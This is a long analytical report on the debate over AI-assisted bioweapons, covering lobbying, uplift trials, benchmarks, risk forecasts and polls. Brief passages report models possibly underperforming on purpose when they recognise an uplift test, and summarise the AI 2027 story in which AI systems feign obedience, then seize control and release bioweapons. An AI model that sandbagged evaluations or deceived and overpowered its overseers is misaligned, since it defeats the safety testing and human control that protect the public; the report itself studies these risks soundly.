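Tristan Harris had put the developer, Meta, in the position that the attacker usually occupies. Theories of campaigning predict that this is hard, but it was easier here because Meta had given its model away. Nobody in the room could establish whether Llama 2's guide was any good. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had testified that the models Anthropic studied were unreliable on such questions, which makes it doubtful that a novice could have followed Llama 2's instructions.

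Zuckerberg's defence also had a long history. According to Semafor, Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw publishing bomb recipes on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, and opponents called it censorship. Congress eventually passed a narrow ban that seems to have had little effect. Feinstein could at least cite real victims, because homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people.

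### Who paid for the advocacy

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation, reports that photographs taken inside the forum show at least two fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The institute is a non-profit that places technology specialists in government offices. The fellows worked for Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, two of the senators who ran the forum.

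Politico traced much of the money to Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows. It gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million several months before the one-sentence statement. In April 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, an influential think tank, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave RAND another $10 million for biosecurity.

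RAND staff also campaigned. Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, drafted a plan for licensing advanced AI and told contacts that he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides. He asked them to keep the plan off the public internet, and RAND said this was because it was unfinished. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, especially those involving biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul".

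Politico quoted several critics of the campaign. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the forum, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University also thought that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and RAND's chief executive had just joined the trust that helps govern it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that placing fellows in Congress was a conflict of interest.

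Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and that many of the groups it funds don't share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But according to a 2022 document that Politico found, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. RAND denied that the grants had affected its recommendations. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

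As other outlets repeated the story, its claims became stronger. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although Politico had found several of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. The Politico article was part of a series by Brendan Bordelon, which *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles* later collected.

The charge of serving Anthropic's interests is weakened, at least on licensing, by the fact that the company's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because an aide who helps write a bill has more influence than a witness, and voters should be able to find out who pays the aide's salary. Neither criticism is evidence about whether the warnings about biology were correct.

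Companies also paid for some of the warnings, as Anthropic did when it hired Casagrande's firm. Few industries commission research showing that their product might kill millions of people, and critics suspect a commercial motive. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), an industry insider dismisses Anthropic's alarms as hype meant to help it corner the market. This suspicion is hard to test because an honest warning and a self-serving one could be worded the same way.

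### Kamala Harris in London

Nineteen days after Politico's article appeared, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London, the day before she joined an international summit on AI safety. She warned of cyberattacks and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions", and said that people often call such threats existential (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

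Kamala Harris then said that a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, might also find that existential. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, which was close to Raji's position. She used the bioweapon to get her audience to agree that AI could be dangerous, then asked them to extend that concern to people it was already hurting.

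Later writers mostly repeated the first half. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, cites her as evidence that dire warnings had reached the top of government, and quotes her as saying that AI-enabled bioweapons could endanger humanity's very existence. In the speech, those words also cover cyberattacks. The same passage of the paper opens with COVID-19, which it says had given the world "a glimpse of the catastrophic potential of biological events".

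### Demonstrations for a wider audience

The public learned about Casagrande's box only in August 2024, more than a year after he carried it into the meeting, but people have continued to retell the story since. An advocate's essay announced in *How to solve AI biosecurity* opens with Casagrande, the box and the test tubes before presenting any evidence about AI.

CivAI, a non-profit founded in 2023, built an app that shows officials a chatbot giving biological advice. The app's makers say that virologists found the steps "by and large correct". They have given about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials, according to *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Watching the answers appear is more convincing than reading a report, but an official with no laboratory training can't tell a correct answer from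 a plausible one. Even a correct answer would not show that a novice could carry out the steps.

In 2023, Amodei raised biology at a hearing on how to regulate AI in general. By December 2025, a House subcommittee had devoted a hearing to biosecurity "at the intersection of AI and biology", at which Pannu testified (Pannu, 2025, *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*). Specialists have more time to be precise at such a hearing, but nobody has an obvious opening to talk about loss of control.

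Amodei returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay that also covered autonomous weapons and threats to democracy. "Biology is by far the area I'm most worried about," he wrote, in a passage that the New York Times quotes. He cited its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against it, whereas in 2023 he had stressed how soon the danger might come. A warning about weak defences stays relevant longer than one with a deadline, and it is at least as much a reason for vaccines and air monitoring as for limits on models.

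The April 2026 New York Times article contains the fullest set of demonstrations so far. Experts shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations about making and using biological weapons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model, said that it gave him ideas he had not thought to ask about. He was so shaken that he went out for a walk. The newspaper withheld the dangerous details, so readers had to decide how far to trust an expert's fear without seeing all the evidence.

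The companies replied that the conversations did not give anyone enough to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Her point is reasonable, and it applies equally to the answers that Anthropic had let Casagrande take to the White House complex three years earlier.

Other advocates argued from probability. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19 under President Biden, accepts that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon. But given how many people are now working on them, he asks, "what are the chances that no one will succeed in the next five years?"

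Jha's question is clever because an optimist has to explain why every attempt would fail. If *N* people try and each has an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 100 attempts, that chance is about 37% if *p* is 1%, and about 99% if *p* is one in 10,000. The dispute is about *p* and about how many people working on biology want to hurt anyone, and Jha's question doesn't settle either.

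### Scenarios and death tolls

The Nuclear Threat Initiative prepared its scenario for the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of heads of government, ministers and generals, who are used to planning around imaginary crises. About one in fourteen infected people dies in the scenario, a terrible toll but one that is easy to picture for anyone who followed the daily figures in 2020. The scenario assumes that AI helps the splinter group succeed. Leaders can use it to see how badly prepared they are for such a pandemic, but not to judge how likely one is or how much limits on AI would reduce the danger.

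Junaid Nabi's *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026) argues that Washington confuses pandemics with bioweapons. On this view, the memory of 2020 can mislead, because a natural virus has no attacker choosing where to release it.

The takeover version reached a wide audience through AI 2027, a story that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company through a race with a Chinese rival and has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, AI systems that have pretended to be obedient wait until they no longer need people, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

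AI 2027 feels like reporting because it includes dates, charts and office politics. The biological attack takes up very little of the story and comes after the AI systems have won the trust of governments and built an economy of robots. Biology makes the ending easy to imagine, but the story's argument is about the years before it, when people might still have stopped.

By autumn 2026, Homeland Security Newswire and others were warning about AI agents that could use laboratories themselves, by ordering materials and directing automated equipment. This warning is relevant to both the misuse and takeover versions of the argument, since an agent that can run a laboratory could act on its own or do the practical work for a terrorist with no laboratory experience. It connects misuse to loss of control better than anything in the 2023 testimony, because the same safeguards on the agent would matter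 in both cases. Not all advocates had shifted their focus to agents, however. The June 2026 letters that *Five Things* (2026) describes pressed for checks on DNA orders.

### What the documents leave open

Nearly all of this record consists of statements meant to persuade or later accounts of private meetings. It can show what speakers intended, as Amodei's testimony does unusually plainly, but it is poor evidence of what listeners thought. Romney said he was frightened, but a frightened senator may support a licensing law, a bigger vaccine budget or no new measures.

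Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the July 2023 hearing, had proposed licensing for advanced AI by that September, but the timing also doesn't show whether Amodei's forecast persuaded them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license AI developers too, Alstott had been circulating his own plan since April, and Hawley was already angry with technology companies for reasons unrelated to viruses.

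The record is also lopsided, because reporters retell the test tube story for its drama but don't write about briefings that left officials unmoved. CivAI's audiences were private, as were most of Casagrande's and Anthropic's, so outsiders can't count how many people changed their minds or in which direction.

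## Trials and tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

The misuse version of the bioweapon argument depends on the factual claim that people get further towards making a biological weapon with AI than without it. Researchers can't test the whole claim directly, so they have asked people to plan attacks on paper, answer hard questions about virology, or do harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. The better studies include a comparison group with the internet but no AI, which the MIT classroom exercise lacked.

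### The first controlled trials

RAND published one of the earliest controlled trials in January 2024. Teams playing attackers wrote plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot, and experts judged how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that RAND had 15 teams and found no significant difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 64% of the time.

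OpenAI reported a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Graders marked their answers on a ten-point scale. Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

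OpenAI's trial found no significant uplift, but with only about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The biologists also gained more than the students did, which doesn't fit well with the usual claim that novices have the most to gain from AI. Anthropic ran a trial in 2024 with 30 experts and Claude 3, and it also found no significant uplift. All these trials used models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

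### The Virology Capabilities Test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers can put to each new model in an afternoon. The Virology Capabilities Test, from April 2025, has probably done more than any other benchmark to raise concern about AI and biology. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to identify the most likely cause. The questions are meant to cover practical knowledge that virologists learn from colleagues and rarely write down.

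TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, puts o3 ahead of 94% of the experts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best human virologists.

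The virologists' average score of 22% understates their ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who later gave the same test to novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that respondents had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at random on a list of ten would be right about once in a thousand tries. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, which most of them would do first in real life.

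The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, helped create the test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and MIT's Media Lab also helped. These groups had an interest in alarming results, but anyone with access to the questions can rerun the test, unlike a private demonstration. It is harder to say what a high score means. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to the risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

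### Anthropic's trials and thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards in its own policy. This was a precaution, because Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards but could no longer rule it out. Part of the reason was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

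Those ratios are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier trials of this kind had extremely small samples, perhaps eight to ten people. Anthropic had treated a fivefold gain as the sign of serious risk, but its comparison group scored about 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached that threshold unless the scale went above 100%.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compiles Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic kept its CB-1 protections, and for one model it found ruling out CB-2 "less clear" than before. It decided that another model had not crossed CB-2 because no single plan was both much improved by the AI's help and likely to succeed. In June 2026,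 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but again judged that it fell short of CB-2.

In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. This is the best evidence so far that AI helps people who already know biology. However, Anthropic wrote the test, sells the model, and employs the best-known person to have predicted the result. It is also the only company that runs trials with experts, and outsiders cannot replicate them.

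Recent models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that a model that recognises an uplift trial may perform below its ability. This might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than expected. If so, a test for misuse would have failed because of a problem usually classed as loss of control. Campaigners who worry about both risks have said little about this.

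### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest study of novices doing biology tasks on a computer, with 57 participants and eight sets of tasks. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several leading models and compare their answers.

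Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so they were right roughly three and a half times as often. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which is an accuracy of 0.22 / 1.22, or 18%. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

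On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI, slightly higher than the virologists, and 5.1% without it. One long virology task showed no gain, with scores of 53% with AI and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

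Nearly 90% of the participants with access to AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is probably the study's strongest evidence against the argument that companies' voluntary precautions are enough.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that AI may be lowering the barriers of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise, but no participant did any laboratory work, so the study provides no evidence about tacit knowledge. They acknowledge that it is an open question how the results carry over to a laboratory.

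### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on that question comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2025 their non-profit, Active Site, brought 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

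The researchers had decided in advance that the main measure would be whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains the difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have put either group ahead.

The AI group did better on other measures. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

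Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter, having no effect, or somewhat more than doubling it. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the main comparison, but it gives a better idea of the plausible range. A tenfold effect on novices, which some early warnings seemed to imply, looks very unlikely for these models.

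The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't rule out a moderate effect. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both were far lower. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Anyone who cites it as proof that AI doesn't help therefore makes the same mistake as people who cite the 4.16 figure.

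The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid for the research. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so it would have been hard for either to influence the outcome.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared five novices who had AI with five who did not. The group with AI tended to do better, but a sample of ten people is too small to conclude much.

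### Why the computer and the laboratory disagree

Part of the difference appears before anyone enters a laboratory. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the virology test by itself, but novices who could consult it and several other models scored 27.7%. The novices did not get or did not use many of the correct answers the models could give.

Hong and colleagues offer the explanation that experts write benchmark questions with the right technical terms and the details that matter, while a novice with a failed experiment doesn't know which details matter and can't easily spot a wrong answer. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used AI more heavily did no better. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, the AI users lost faith in their chatbots, while the people without chatbots became more convinced that one would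 have helped.

Benchmarks and trials can also give different results because a benchmark scores each answer separately, while somebody building a virus has to get every stage right. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the chance of completing all three rises to 0.6³, or 21.6%. That is useful help, but in groups of 76 it means about 16 finishers instead of 9 or 10. A trial would miss a difference of that size more often than not, so the benchmarks and the trials could both be right.

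### Tacit knowledge and the sceptics

Sceptics have long argued that people trying to make biological weapons lack skill, not information. On this view, chatbots help with finding information, which was already easy. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells "and hoping it will produce a virus".

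*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews research on whether AI might raise the danger through chatbots that help with planning or specialised tools that help design biological agents. It finds the research on both "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in its methods and openness, and concludes that models of the time posed no immediate risk. In their 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the US National Academies similarly thought that existing tools could help design toxins but not a new virus, and that someone would still have to make whatever a computer designed.

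The criticism of the early evidence is still sound, because even the trials with comparison groups were too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The conclusions about what AI could do are more outdated, because models can now design viruses that infect bacteria, although that is far from causing a human pandemic.

The laboratory trial supports the sceptics less than its main result suggests. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded. That task, at least, was easier to do without tacit knowledge than almost anyone had assumed. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, mentioned in Homeland Security Newswire's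 *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, also found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

This matters because the two barriers would last for different lengths of time. A more capable chatbot may not help novices much if they fail because they are clumsy, but the next version may fix the problem if they fail because the chatbot is wrong.

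However, the trial left out much of what makes an attack difficult. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included the right ones. They did not have to find money, buy ingredients without arousing suspicion, combine the tasks into one project, or keep the work secret. Someone who succeeded in the trial would still have been far from making a weapon.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with people who have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such people may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 results gave some support to this view. If it is right, researchers ran their largest laboratory trial with the group that AI helps least, partly because people were frightened by the idea of a novice using a chatbot.

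### What newer models might change

The standard reply to the laboratory trial is that its models date from mid-2025. Participants received GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks, and models' scores on the virology test have risen considerably since then. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

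The reply is fair, but it only shows that the old result may be out of date. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory result for 2026 models. The newest human trial is in *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection had 20 people plan on paper with either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can show whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3 but not whether either model helps people more than a search engine does. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

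*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) about what a repeat of the Active Site trial would find. After learning the 2025 results, they expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts should be treated with caution, because the same people had predicted 27% for the AI group in the original trial and the actual figure was 5%. The virologists were the furthest out, at 40%. Virologists' public warnings deserve similar caution, since knowing how to do lab work is evidently different from knowing how well a beginner would do it.

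### From test scores to the risk of an epidemic

These results do not measure the probability of an attack. Estimating that requires estimating how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of them would try, and how much AI would help. David Manheim, who studies such risks, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

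Small yearly risks are easier to judge over a longer period. If the yearly risk *r* stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰, which is about 3% for a yearly risk of 0.3% and about 14% for 1.5%. The experts forecast the risk for 2028 only, so the ten-year figures are illustrations rather than their predictions.

In a different scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, or about 12% over ten years. Two kinds of safeguards lowered that estimate to 0.4% a year, or about 4% over ten years. Companies would have to keep their frontier models closed, so that nobody could download them, and protect them against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous answers. Major economies would also have to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers.

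This is encouraging for anyone who wants rules, but it doesn't show which rules reduce the risk. The 0.4% estimate assumes both the first kind, which includes a frontier limit, and the second, which is a downstream control. It therefore doesn't show that limits on AI alone would cut the risk by two-thirds. The experts also brought their estimate nearly back to where it started without assuming a pause or a cap on capability.

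The 1.5% forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but the institute found that o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their own panel, the median forecast was still 0.3%, even though they defined an outbreak more broadly. It fell to 0.2% after the panel learned the results of the laboratory trial. Because the panels were different, this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that people may be less alarmed by a test score than they said they would be.

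Parry and colleagues also found that the panel's median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a future trial showed 25% of novices succeeding with AI and only 5% without it. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only about double the forecast risk, presumably because skill is one obstacle among several. GovAI estimates a larger increase. Under its stated assumptions, AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by lone attackers or very small groups from 0.15% to 1.0%.

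All of these estimates are highly uncertain. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their definition also includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, so the median is not an estimate of bioterrorism alone. The surveys are more useful for identifying which evidence would change people's minds than for estimating how likely an attack is.

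### Amodei's forecast, three years later

Dario Amodei told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI models would fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon.

He was right about the direction, and he predicted how fast models' knowledge would improve better than most specialists did. Less than two years after he spoke, a model beat nearly all the virologists who took a test of practical problems, which the experts in the institute's survey had not expected until the 2030s. His own company's trials, whose value as evidence is uncertain, found no significant uplift with Claude 3 but later found a clear effect on written plans.

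Amodei's forecast that AI would supply "all the missing steps" had not come true by the time of the Active Site trial, almost exactly two years after the hearing. The models in the trial still got important steps wrong, and the forecast's condition about safeguards doesn't explain the errors, because the researchers had switched the safety filters off. A year later Anthropic still judged that its models fell short of the CB-2 threshold, though that threshold concerns novel weapons and is higher than the one Amodei described. For known weapons, Anthropic said it could not rule the danger out.

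On the public evidence, Amodei's forecast was roughly right about the information AI can provide but too early about its help with laboratory work. It could still prove right about the models of July 2026, which no one has tested in a laboratory. Because he predicted a risk rather than an event, no single trial could have refuted him. The newspaper version of the forecast, that AI could help create bioweapons in as little as two years, is much less well supported.

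Campaigners can fairly say that leading models beat most virologists at working out why an experiment failed, and that they help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. They can also say that the companies making these models can't rule out serious help with known weapons. This evidence makes a decent case for requiring tests before release, ideally including independent laboratory trials, since money and a few months could reduce the biggest uncertainty. It makes a weaker case for a cap or a pause, which would need either better evidence of danger or an argument that waiting for it is too risky.

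Saying that anyone with a chatbot can start a pandemic is an overstatement. In September 2026 Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that his side anticipated a shock in biology within a year, potentially including "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". He also co-wrote the Zhang study, so he knows the evidence well. But nothing in the trials supports a date that close, and a median forecast of 0.2% a year is far lower than his prediction implies.

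This evidence gives little support to the takeover version of the argument, in which an AI system itself releases a pathogen, because in every trial a person was in charge and did the work. Models working alone score higher than the novices they assist, and the models' own scores are more relevant to this version. But an AI system would still need people to do the physical work, or a laboratory that could run without them.

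## Opinion surveys: fear of AI bioweapons and the memory of COVID-19

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of adults nationwide were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

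The misuse version of the bioweapon argument therefore builds on the more common fear. But the reported results of both polls are about harm in general, so someone who worries about people misusing AI may be thinking of a scammer who clones a grandchild's voice rather than a bioweapon.

People also take loss of control seriously. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. In 2023 Amodei had told senators that long-term risks were too abstract for policymakers to approach directly.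 Whether or not that was true of policymakers, by autumn 2026 the public was worried about losing control of AI without first needing a story about viruses.

### Where biological attack ranks

Pollsters have rarely listed biological attack alongside other dangers, so its rank has to be inferred. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% of rising inequality and 33% of human extinction. The reported risks do not include a biological attack.

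For Anthropic's first survey of the general public, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. The survey ran from 1 November to 11 December 2025. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). Anthropic (2026) writes that people cited terrorism more often than AI "going rogue", but its summary gives no figure for terrorism.

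The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. Anthropic adds that for all but three of the harms, most people were "not worried". Terrorists using AI ranked below the top three fears and above the last, so between 27% and 50% of Americans worried about it. Terrorism also covers bombings and cyberattacks, so worry about biological attack alone may be lower, although a vivid example can sometimes alarm people more than the general category does.

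The most direct question comes from Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group with an interest in the answer. From 6 to 11 September 2025, its pollster asked 2,000 adults whether, in the next few years, AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous". The examples were developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, or blackmailing users. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Someone worried only about blackmail would have answered yes. Because the question was about what could happen, people could also have answered yes without being worried.

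In a Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that 43% thought it very likely. Much of the campaign's material warns instead of a lone attacker. The two threats point to different remedies, since a voter who fears the Chinese government may want American companies to build AI faster.

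These percentages depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. The share of respondents who fear an AI catastrophe is 27% in Anthropic's survey, 33% in the ABC poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's. Some of the difference could reflect a real change in opinion, because Anthropic's survey came about ten months earlier and Quinnipiac's followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. But the ABC poll came after Quinnipiac's and still produced a much lower figure, because "high risk" is a stricter test than being somewhat concerned that something could happen. The 33% and 73% figures could therefore both be accurate descriptions of the same public.

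### What people mention without prompting

A list of dangers puts ideas into people's heads. Open questions avoid this, and on those the fear of biological attack almost disappears.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) draws on a survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain the main reason in their own words. Of this group, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% inaccurate information, 17% control of AI, and 11% crime or other nefarious uses. Those who mentioned crime or nefarious uses make up about 6% of all adults (0.57 × 0.11). Pew illustrated that category with one answer, about criminals faking people's faces and voices.

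Civiqs, a polling company, tracked the opinions of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August 2025 and asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" Its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorts the answers into 11 themes. Misinformation and mistakes came first at 21%, malicious use second at 14%, and job loss fifth at 9%. None of the themes is about biological threats. The people worried about malicious use wrote about scammers, hackers, thieves and propaganda. A few may have mentioned viruses, but not enough to form a theme.

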